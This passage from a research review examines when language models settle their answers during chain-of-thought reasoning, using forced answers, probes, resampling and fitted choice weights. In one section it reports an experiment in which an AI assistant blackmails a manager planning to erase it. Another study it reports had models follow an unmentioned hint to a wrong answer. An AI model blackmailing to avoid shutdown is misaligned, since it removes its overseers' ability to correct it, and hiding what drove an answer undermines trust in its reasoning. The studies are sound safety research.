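A simpler method needs no access to hidden states. The experimenter stops the reasoning partway, inserts the marker that ends it, and makes the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. This gives a series of forced answers, *A<sub>0</sub>* to *A<sub>n</sub>*, where *A<sub>0</sub>* is the answer before any reasoning. The last switch comes right after sentence

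*t\* = the largest i for which A<sub>i</sub> ≠ A<sub>i+1</sub>*

Suppose the forced answers in the dinner example are Sakura, Sakura, Bellini, Sakura, Sakura, Bellini, Bellini, Bellini. Then *t\** is 4, because the answer changes to Bellini with the fifth sentence and stays there. The single "Bellini" after the second sentence is a transient flip. Such flips happened about three times per response on multiple-choice and numerical questions. To filter them out, Datta and colleagues also used a smoothed version that counts a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences.

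Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When it had to choose one tool from a list, the forced answer almost never changed, which fits the early readouts in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Simple rules for stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

The results are good evidence that much of the text is unnecessary for reaching the answer, but "decide early" is a stronger claim. A forced answer is what the model would reply if cut off, and it may be only the best available guess. We can also identify the last switch only after seeing the rest of the response. If the model spends 300 tokens checking whether Sakura is open and finds that it is, the forced answer stays the same throughout, but the check could have changed it. The smoothing may also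 discard moments when the model seriously considered the other restaurant.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that predicts future events. Its forced answer matched its most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of those from early 2026. For about two thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the candidate already ahead. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the candidates. In this model, reasoning seems to have mostly strengthened an existing preference, although a third of the answers differed.

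Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared forced answers with a probe and with a monitor, a separate language model that read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the hidden states contain information the text doesn't reveal, and they call the reasoning "performative".

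The measure was how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than that of the other two methods as the response went on. A value near zero means that the accuracies rose at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
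| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and answers to its questions were readable almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Training the probe only on MMLU questions may have made it worse on GPQA, but forced answers, which need no training, show the same difference. The difference is much smaller in GPT-OSS, so question difficulty does not fully explain it.

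Boppana and colleagues also looked at passages where the text backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. These occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot at some point, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty rather than just a habit of style. However, the evidence was inconsistent on whether the shift and the passage came at the same moment.

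"Performative" may also be too strong a word for the reasoning on easy questions. The monitor could identify an answer only once the text had indicated one, so the same gap would appear whether the model was checking an answer it was fairly confident in or writing out reasoning without using it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used early exits on several model families. They found that reasoning typically moves from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the text ends. Because the stable answer appears only after some of the reasoning, the earlier steps could have influenced it.

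### A choice that is readable only at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) report nearly the opposite result for another choice between acting and not acting. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt. The AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 when measured a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but it was 0.976 at the end.

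The early hidden states did contain information about the kind of gap in each conversation. There were five kinds, such as a factual error or a missing source. Before the reasoning, a probe identified the kind with a balanced accuracy of 50.6%, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 33.5%. Mendi and Bent infer that the model first represents what kind of situation it is in and then works out what to do.

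The researchers took more care than most to rule out shortcuts. When they mixed ordinary conversations with ones built around a gap, a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart, so they compared only conversations from the same source. They also checked every result against the text-only classifier. Applying the same controls to the tool-calling questions would show how much of that early signal was already in the wording of the prompt.

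The model also needed its reasoning to stay silent when it should have. It spoke at 98.9% of those moments when it had to answer directly, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. Mendi and Bent then tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the text short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the originals than filler alone did, a reliable but modest effect. Extra computation can't explain this difference, because the filler gave the model just as many tokens.

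The late jump in the probe's score warrants some caution because the experiment sampled only four points in the reasoning of 196 examples, and by the end the text may already have stated the decision. In full-length conversations, there was also a modest early signal beyond what was evident from the text.

Mendi and Bent contrast this model with a version they fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. They could read that version's decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, and they conclude that it commits immediately. But at that point the decision is the next token, and at the end of the other model's reasoning it is nearly the next token. Any model must have the information for its next token by the time it writes that token, so both high scores are close to inevitable.

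### Reading the next word instead of the answer

The same problem can arise partway through the reasoning. If a model is about to write "Bellini has the shorter walk", its hidden state must contain what it needs to produce "Bellini", even if it will later choose Sakura. A probe might find "Bellini" there, and a researcher might mistake this for the model's current choice.

To test this, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same positions in the text, one to identify the next candidate the model would mention and the other to identify its final answer. For the main test, they chose the token before the first mention of a wrong candidate, where the right one had not yet appeared, so the two targets always differed.

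On artificial puzzles with several candidates, the probes on Qwen3.5-4B identified which candidate the model would mention next 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. They identified its final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% for the next mention and 24.0% for the final answer.

The researchers also followed the final answer as the Qwen model approached its conclusion:

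| Position of the hidden state | Final answer identified |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer first appears in the conclusion | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

The drop after the answer appears implies that the peak largely reflects the word that was about to come, since the model had not abandoned its answer two tokens after writing it.

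To check that the probe could have found a final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the hidden states. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, well above the 22.1% they had observed. The original hidden states are therefore unlikely to contain a signal of that form and strength, but the model could encode its answer in another way. The puzzles also have to be worked out in steps, and Llama did no better than chance when it answered them without reasoning, so we shouldn't expect to find an answer in the hidden states before the model has had a chance to compute it.

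Han and colleagues report a counterexample themselves. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, let it reason, and used probes that could draw on all the text so far. In one of the two layers they had chosen in advance, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by 23.0. The final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above baseline before the text had referred to any option by its letter. This probe was tracking the answer the model would give rather than the correct one, since on the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it picked the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%.

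In an exploratory test on the puzzles, the researchers replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. This switched the next mention to the other candidate in 70.0% of cases but changed the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. This suggests that what the model mentions next can be largely separate from what it finally chooses. A more targeted steering experiment was uninformative because it failed a check. The researchers tried to change the answer at the point where the model writes it, and this failed in all 400 cases.

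### Why the studies disagree

Nobody has yet varied one factor at a time. Han and colleagues tried to run two models on both the puzzles and MMLU, but their next-mention probes didn't train reliably on the puzzles, so they couldn't tell which difference had reversed the result. Still, four differences between the studies seem to matter.

A model's hidden states may contain the answer to a question before it writes any reasoning, but only if it can answer the question in one forward pass. Which questions it can answer this way depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it, and found that answers to the same MMLU questions were generally readable earlier in larger models. So if a 4-billion-parameter model needs a page of reasoning to answer a question, that tells us little about whether a model a hundred times its size needs it too.

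Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on their written reasoning than other models do, because reinforcement learning rewards them for reasoning that leads to correct answers. Their results on GPT-OSS 20B lend this some support, but Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are also reasoning models, and their tool choices were readable from the start. The tasks also differed, so the effect of training remains unclear.

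The position of the hidden state affects what a probe is likely to find. A probe just before the answer is almost guaranteed to predict it, and a probe just before another candidate's name may pick up that candidate instead. This next-mention effect is less of a problem before the first word of reasoning, when the answer is still hundreds of tokens away, so it doesn't explain the early results on tool calls.

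The results also depend on the type of probe. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, while probes that used attention to combine hidden states from the whole response so far succeeded. Mendi and Bent used linear probes on single tokens, so their flat results in the middle of the reasoning may partly reflect a weak method. Their result from before the reasoning is more convincing, because the tool-calling study found a strong signal there with the same kind of probe.

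### A leaning or a commitment

Even if a model's answers can be predicted accurately across many questions before it writes anything, its answer to any one of them may not be fixed. Suppose a model chooses the better-reviewed restaurant in nine out of ten dinner questions. A probe that detects which restaurant has better reviews will predict the answer 90% of the time. But the model might still choose differently if its written reasoning brought up that the better-reviewed restaurant closes at eight.

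The anachronism results are the clearest evidence for this distinction. Qwen 2.5 7B's final answers were almost perfectly predictable, and removing the reasoning changed only 6% of them, but misleading reasoning changed 78%. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning contrary reasoning can overturn them. By the definition used in this report, the model had a leaning but had not yet committed. On the social questions, misleading reasoning changed only 14% of its answers, so some leanings are much firmer than others.

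A model that follows misleading text in its edited reasoning may just be continuing the argument, since the text looks like its own, without weighing its options. The openness test would be stricter because it compares relevant notes with irrelevant ones.

An early choice may also be the result of a comparison, since the multiple-choice experiments show that some models can judge listed options before they write anything. A probe's early reading applies only to the run it came from. An experimenter has to let the model continue many times from the same opening sentences to find out whether they could have ended in "Bellini".

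## How long the outcome stays open while the text is written

Suppose a model continues the same half-written answer 100 times. If 60 continuations recommend Sakura and 40 recommend Bellini, the outcome is still open. These shares are the outcome distribution at that point in the text. Computing it at successive points shows when sampling the remaining tokens no longer changes the outcome.

### Replacing one token at a time

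Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, do this for every token of an answer. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has four steps:

1. The model writes one answer with greedy decoding, and the researchers record the most probable tokens at each position.
2. At each position, they keep the text before it and add each token that had a probability of at least 5%, including the one the model wrote.
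3. From each of these beginnings, the model writes 30 continuations with random sampling.
4. A second model extracts the final answers, and the researchers average them, giving more weight to more probable tokens.

If *o<sub>t,w</sub>* is the distribution of answers after token *w* at position *t*, the outcome distribution at that position is

*o<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>w</sub> p(w | text before t) × o<sub>t,w</sub>*

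Suppose the model answers the dinner question with "Tonight the reviews matter most, so Sakura", and that each of the first four tokens had one alternative. The percentages are the shares of continuations that end in Sakura. (For simplicity, the example counts all continuations equally, while Bigelow and colleagues also weight each by its probability.)

| Position | Token written | Alternative | Sakura overall |
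|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tonight" (probability 0.80): 60% | "Honestly" (0.20): 65% | 61% |
| 2 | "the" (0.70): 60% | "your" (0.30): 60% | 60% |
| 3 | "reviews" (0.60): 90% | "walk" (0.40): 15% | 60% |
| 4 | "matter" (0.75): 91% | "are" (0.25): 87% | 90% |

At the third position, Sakura's overall share is 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 15%, or 60%. Once the model has written "reviews", the share rises to 90%. Bigelow and colleagues call such a word a forking token, because replacing it with a likely alternative leads to very different outcomes. The other three choices change the wording but hardly affect the recommendation.

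The share after the written token is the overall share at the next position, since both describe continuations of the same text. The overall share at the current position is therefore the average of the shares that could follow. In a sampled text, Sakura's share doesn't rise or fall on average, and it changes only because of which token the sampler draws.

### Forks in real answers

Bigelow and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions each. One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. After the model wrote "Mia" at token 34, nearly all the probability was on Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and the rest of the text gave reasons for that answer. The model's confidence was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last, so the end of the text alone would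 not have revealed the earlier uncertainty.

In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. When it began to write the result, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The model wrote "9.8", which settled the outcome on the wrong answer. In a maths problem, the points where the outcome could change were opening brackets before remarks that the solution didn't need.

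A statistical model detected at least one abrupt change in 27% to 43% of the answers to maths and knowledge questions. The share was 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names, 7% for short stories and zero for a simple coin puzzle. Often there was no change because the language model favoured one answer throughout.

The researchers also estimated the chance that a sampled text avoids every token that would move the outcome probabilities far from those of the greedy text. With two possible answers, "far" means a shift of about 42 percentage points in each answer's probability. The average chance was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. It can be this low even when the risk at each token is small. For example, a 2% risk at each of 100 tokens leaves a 13% chance of avoiding every such shift.

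Analysing one answer took about a million generated tokens, or roughly $2 with GPT-3.5, and some of the same researchers later put the figure at millions of tokens. The number of continuations also limits the precision. With 30 continuations, an estimate of a true 60% share has a standard error of 9 points, so a curve can jump up and down even when the true share stays the same. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Forking Fast* with up to 1,000 continuations per token, which reduces the error to 1.5 points. Most of the jitter disappeared, and the curves were flat or drifted slowly, except at a few forks where they still changed sharply.

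The main data covered 100 multiple-choice questions and 1.77 billion tokens, from two models with 8 billion parameters. A smoothing method reduced the computation to about an eighth with little loss of accuracy overall, but it didn't help at the largest forks, which matter most here. So forks are real, but the impression that an answer depends on almost every token was partly due to noise.

Many forks don't look like a choice between answers. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes, only as illustrations, three maths problems in which Llama-3.2-3B went wrong at a very common word or punctuation mark. In one, the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened a direction in the hidden states that favours common words, the model wrote "invited" instead and solved the problem. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026),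 which picks its forking points by the model's confidence, found that 83% of them on a set of competition problems fell within or just after a key reasoning step. These forks were typically at variables, digits and operators.

### Which sentences move the outcome

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so researchers often resample whole sentences instead. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. At every sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that started just before it. The model often wrote nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only replacements with a different meaning:

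*importance of S = D<sub>KL</sub>(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)*

The KL divergence, *D<sub>KL</sub>*, is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20 for a five-digit number. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. The share of correct continuations then rose steeply, although the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this change.

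Across the 20 chains of thought, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt most influenced the outcome. Calculations had seemed most influential when the model was forced to answer early, because a calculation immediately changes the answer the model can give. But a calculation often just carries out an earlier plan, so the model would have reached it anyway.

Deleting a sentence may also have little effect if the model makes the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant can blackmail the manager who plans to erase it. In all four models tested, sentences about the assistant's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences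 that planned the blackmail changed it more. A reason in the text may therefore contribute little to the choice it seems to explain, though the model could still represent that reason without writing it.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, and similar ones taken from other texts, had little effect on blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. Experiments that insert text from elsewhere can therefore make an outcome look more settled than it is. This may apply to the edited reasoning that Cox and colleagues used, at least where the models ignored it.

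Some outcomes depend on many sentences rather than one. Macar and colleagues also gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose chains of thought that ended in B without mentioning the hint, copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and resampled the rest 100 times. The share of B answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint had affected many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

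### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues made models give an answer after each sentence of their reasoning, to find the sentence that settles the answer. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that most raises the model's confidence in its forced answer. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the rise at the boundary was typically 4.6 times the second-largest rise. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma-4-26B's reasoning, depending on the task, and 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's.

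The sharp rise comes partly from how they selected the data. They kept only chains of thought where the model answered wrongly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This excluded chains where the model leaned towards the right answer from the start.

They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it doesn't influence the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems:

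| Numbers changed | Answer survives damage before the boundary | Answer survives damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters, but its comparison with the later text is uneven. When the researchers damaged the text before the boundary, they also cut off everything after it, so the model had no undamaged text to rely on. They left the earlier text intact when they damaged the later text, yet changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the later text can also influence the answer.

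Before the boundary, the model often gave a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69. Separate chains of thought for the same maths problem shared most of these early guesses, so they aren't random. But a model forced to stop in the middle of a calculation might output its latest intermediate result, which would also recur from run to run, so the guesses may not be rival answers.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model answering correctly when interrupted and its answer staying correct at every later point. Neither measure shows whether all continuations would reach the same answer. In the binary-digit problem, continuations had begun to favour 19 before the model could have given that answer if interrupted. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can shift probability between answers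 without changing the one the model gives when interrupted, and suggest sampling as a next step.

### Hidden states and the road not taken

Resampling shows which endings are possible, but not whether the model represents them. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combined Forking Paths Analysis with steering and probes in Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model.

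In their main example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but wrote "loss" at token 114, and the outcome distribution swung from "3% profit" to "3% loss".

Zur and colleagues built a steering vector from 500 texts that ended in the desired answer and 500 that didn't. They added it from a given token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured success as the answer's share with steering minus its usual share. Steering towards "profit" worked fairly well until token 114, after which its success fell to nearly zero. Across positions, success correlated with how probable the desired answer already was, with a correlation of 0.57 in this example and an average of 0.64 over four examples. They conclude that a model is easiest to steer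 before it has committed to an answer.

Four examples are very few, and the researchers chose questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten trials. The correlation is also narrower than their conclusion, because it shows that steering towards an answer works better when that answer is already fairly likely, which isn't the same as the model being uncertain. If an answer already has a 95% share, the model is nearly certain, but steering could raise that share by only 5 points.

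Steering could also weaken because it starts later. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a one-step intervention meant to start step-by-step reasoning had less effect the later it came. But a later start alone wouldn't easily explain a sudden drop at the word "loss". The drop fits the idea that the outcome was already settled, or at least that this vector couldn't counteract the text written so far.

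In the second experiment, Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the whole outcome distribution from a single hidden state. One probe used hidden states from Llama, which had written the text, and the other used hidden states from Gemma-2 2B, which had only read it. If the text alone revealed the likely outcomes, both probes should do equally well. Over ten algebra questions, the average error (KL divergence) was 0.11 for Llama and 0.19 for Gemma, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

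For scale, if the true split is 60% Sakura and 40% Bellini, predicting 37% for Sakura gives a divergence of about 0.11 (using natural logarithms), and predicting 30% gives about 0.19. Llama's hidden states seem to contain some extra information about its possible answers, but most of the improvement over the simple guess was also possible with Gemma.

Gemma-2 2B is a smaller model and may represent algebra less well, which could explain the gap. A stronger outside model would be a better control. The researchers also tested the probes on tokens held out of training, but neighbouring tokens usually have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe could do well by recognising which part of a text a token came from. Even a perfect prediction that 40% of continuations will give "Bellini" doesn't show that the hidden state contains anything about Bellini's merits, so this result is only weak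 evidence that the model represents the alternative.

### A comparison under way, or chance carried forward

A 60–40 split in the middle of a text may mean that the model is still comparing the restaurants. It may also mean that the next few draws will favour one of them by chance and the model will then write whatever fits that choice. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes the second possibility with an idealised model, in which a language model draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its initial leanings, and then writes reasoning that is unlikely to contradict it. The outcome would be open before the draw and nearly settled afterwards, even though the language model had not compared the options.

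The actress example fits this description well. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, while language models decide "on the fly". A storyteller who says "hole" instead of "hotel" by mistake won't normally move the story into a hole, but a model might. Models don't always decide this way, since Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes has a rhyme ready before it begins the line.

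The outcome distribution can't show whether a model is weighing alternatives, because it changes over a sampled text only as a result of which tokens the sampler draws, whatever the model is doing. It can also put all its weight on one answer before the model has compared the options. If a model always lists the merits of both restaurants and finds Sakura clearly better, every continuation from the first token will end in "Sakura", even though the comparison takes place fifty tokens later.

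The outcome can also depend on both chance and evaluation. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, using eight prompts on which its answers varied, with 46% yes on average. They measured how much each kind of sentence changed the share of yes answers. Remarks that an applicant was overqualified consistently lowered that share, and facts irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. For any one prompt, the résumé was the same in every run, but the model wrote down different facts and then responded to them in a fairly regular way. If it had fully weighed the résumé before writing, we would expect its choice of facts to matter less.

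To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the evidence without changing the luck. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible. It draws a random number *u<sub>v</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each token *v*, turns it into noise, adds the noise to the logit *z<sub>v</sub>* and picks the largest total:

*token = the v with the largest z<sub>v</sub> + g<sub>v</sub>, where g<sub>v</sub> = −log(−log u<sub>v</sub>)*

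This gives each token exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1. Suppose Sakura has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and Bellini has 1.5 and 0.6. Sakura wins by 2.3 to 2.1. If new evidence raises Bellini's logit to 1.9 and the noise stays the same, Bellini wins by 2.5 to 2.3, and the change must be due to the evidence. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the trick to find out what a model would have written after a change to its internals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies it to prompts by recording the noise behind one text and replaying it after changing the instructions.

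For the dinner question, one could find a token like "reviews", insert a note about Bellini's rating just before or after it, and replay the noise, with an irrelevant note of the same length as a control. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change | Comparison still under way | Chance carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Better ratings for Bellini, same noise | More runs switch to Bellini as its rating rises | About as few runs switch as with the irrelevant note |
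| Same ratings, new noise | Answers vary mainly when the restaurants are close in merit | Answers vary even when one restaurant is clearly better |
| "walk" in place of "reviews", same ratings | The answer changes only if the merits are close | The answer usually follows the new word |

None of the studies above ran this experiment. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that would make the evidence easier to measure than restaurant ratings do. A player tries four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show it 50% of the time, and then names the odd one. The probability that a given button is the odd one can be calculated exactly. For button A, it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%, after one red and 52% after two. The researchers also found that hidden states in gpt-oss-20b changed from round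 to round in line with a fitted model of how evidence accumulates.

A model that always follows the latest favourable remark would also switch to Bellini, without comparing anything, so the experimenter should vary both ratings. If the model compares the ratings, a note that Bellini has 4.2 stars should make it switch to Bellini when Sakura has 3.9, but not when Sakura has 4.8.

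## Whether choices follow a stable trade-off, and whether models can report it

Researchers can vary the attributes of two options, such as price or distance, over hundreds of questions and estimate a numerical weight for each attribute in a model's choices. This is weighing in the most literal sense. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

### Recovering weights from choices

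Suppose a model has to choose between two flats, A and B, that differ only in rent and commute. The usual choice model is a logistic regression. It has the same form as the probes described earlier, but its inputs are the visible differences between the options:

*p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = c + w<sub>r</sub>d<sub>r</sub> + w<sub>t</sub>d<sub>t</sub>*

Here *d<sub>r</sub>* is how much cheaper A is, in hundreds of euros a month, and *d<sub>t</sub>* is how much shorter its commute is, in tens of minutes. We want to find the weights *w<sub>r</sub>* and *w<sub>t</sub>*. The constant *c* covers any preference for the flat listed first, and we can set it to zero for now.

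If the commutes are equal and A is €100 cheaper, *s* is *w<sub>r</sub>*. Suppose the model picks A in 65 of 100 answers. The weight of €100 in rent is then the logarithm of the odds, log(65/35), or 0.62. Suppose also that when the rents are equal and A's commute is ten minutes shorter, the model picks A 71 times in 100. The weight of ten minutes is then log(71/29), or 0.90, so ten minutes of commuting count as much as about €145 a month. We can use these weights to predict a choice the model hasn't made yet. If A costs €200 more but has a commute 20 minutes shorter, *s* is −1.24 + 1.80 = 0.56, and the model should pick A about 64% of the time.

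In real experiments several attributes usually differ at once, and a computer searches for the weights that make all the observed answers most probable. With *y* = 1 for each choice of A and *y* = 0 for each choice of B, it maximises

*Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]*

To estimate *c*, the experimenter shows each pair in both orders. If the model picked the first of two identical flats 60% of the time, *c* would be 0.41, so being listed first would be worth about €65 a month.

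If a model's choices always follow the same weighted sum, scaling up the estimated weights keeps improving the fit, because it pushes the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights, and only the ratios between weights mean much.

Economists derive the same kind of formula from a theory about how people choose. In this theory, each option has a utility, random noise is added to it, and the person takes the option with the highest total. The noise has the same Gumbel distribution as in the trick for replaying a model's random draws. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) applies this approach to language models' choices in an experiment on immigration decisions. But the formula can also fit choices made in other ways, so a good fit doesn't confirm the theory.

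### How well a weighted sum predicts

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted weights to models' choices between invented drugs, public policies and software products. Each option had four attributes at a low, medium or high level. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option in a pair was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

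They fitted the weights on 400 problems and tested them on another 100. Each problem came in four versions, which combined two orders of the attributes with two orders of the options, and the models answered each version three times. They replied with a letter and the attribute that mattered most, such as "A. Safety."

On the new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the answers. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and one that just counted each option's advantages predicted 63.4%. The models therefore favoured some attributes over others, and these preferences carried over to new problems.

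No formula could have predicted every answer, because the models sometimes answered the same problem differently. On average, any two of the twelve answers to a problem agreed 73.3% of the time. That is about the rate expected if a model gave its most common answer 84% of the time, so even an ideal formula would probably predict only around 84% of single answers. The weighted sum seems to capture most of what was predictable.

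The table shows how often the fitted weights predicted each model's choice, and how often the model named the attribute that best explained that choice according to those weights. The figures are averages over the three themes.

| Model | Choice predicted, without thinking | Choice predicted, with thinking | Reason matched, without thinking | Reason matched, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
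| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

"With thinking" meant a higher effort setting for the GPT models, a thinking mode that was switched on for Qwen, and a separately trained version of the model for Ministral. The drop in Ministral's results may therefore come from the different training.

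### What disturbs the trade-off

The 73.3% agreement between answers to the same problem also measures how unstable the trade-off was. The attributes the models named were even less stable, with 62.4% agreement. Both figures mix the effects of order with random sampling, so they don't show how much of the variation came from listing an option first or an attribute last.

Attributes that were obviously irrelevant had little influence. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with "packaging symmetry" or "label border thickness", the models named the replacement as the main reason in at most 0.3% of answers. According to the fitted weights, the replacement was the most important attribute in 1.1% to 1.6% of cases.

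Showing models what others had chosen had more effect. In *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had four older GPT and Llama models choose which questions to open on a simulated question-and-answer website. They shuffled the questions every time, and had the models score each one first so that the models wouldn't simply work down the list. When view counts were visible, all four models concentrated their choices on fewer questions. Each choice raised that question's count, so early leads could grow.

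The researchers then gave the nine least popular questions 50 views each before the experiment started. The models opened these questions significantly more often than before, but most of the original favourites stayed popular. In terms of the choice model, popularity acted like one more attribute with a positive weight. This may not be a mistake, since a person might also take a high view count as a sign that a question is worth reading.

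*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model it tested shifted towards an answer that a majority had supposedly given, and that models shifted more when they were less certain. A fixed weight would be enough to produce this pattern. If an opposing majority lowers *s* by 1, a model that gave its answer a 50% probability drops to 27%, while one that gave its answer 95% drops only to 87%. The paper also found that models conformed more when the majority's statements had a more natural tone, so wording matters as well as information.

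### The same choices without a comparison

The fitted weights are good evidence that several attributes affect a model's answers, but much weaker evidence that the model compares the options while producing an answer.

Freedman and Toni also fitted a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination of differences between the options. It predicted 80.6% of the new answers, almost the same as the weighted sum. The table isn't a fully independent alternative, because it relied on a weighted sum where it had few or no examples. But it shows why predictive success can't settle whether a model weighs its options. With four attributes and five possible differences on each, there are only 625 combinations, so a list of 625 answers could reproduce any weighted sum exactly. Like the dictionary that Shannon imagined for chess, such a list would give sensible choices without comparing anything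 when the choice is made.

Averages over many answers can also hide how a model made each choice. Suppose a model choosing between two flats uses only the rent in 60% of its answers and only the commute in the other 40%. A logistic regression would give both attributes a positive weight, although no answer was based on both. Testing larger differences would distinguish this model from one that follows a weighted sum. If flat A is cheaper but farther away, the first model picks it 60% of the time whether it saves €50 or €500, whereas the second picks it more often as the saving grows.

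Even a model that does compute a weighted sum could do so in two ways. It could give each flat a total value and compare the totals, or it could compare the rents, compare the commutes and add up the differences. If *a* and *b* are the attributes of the two flats, the results are always identical:

*w·a − w·b = w·(a − b)*

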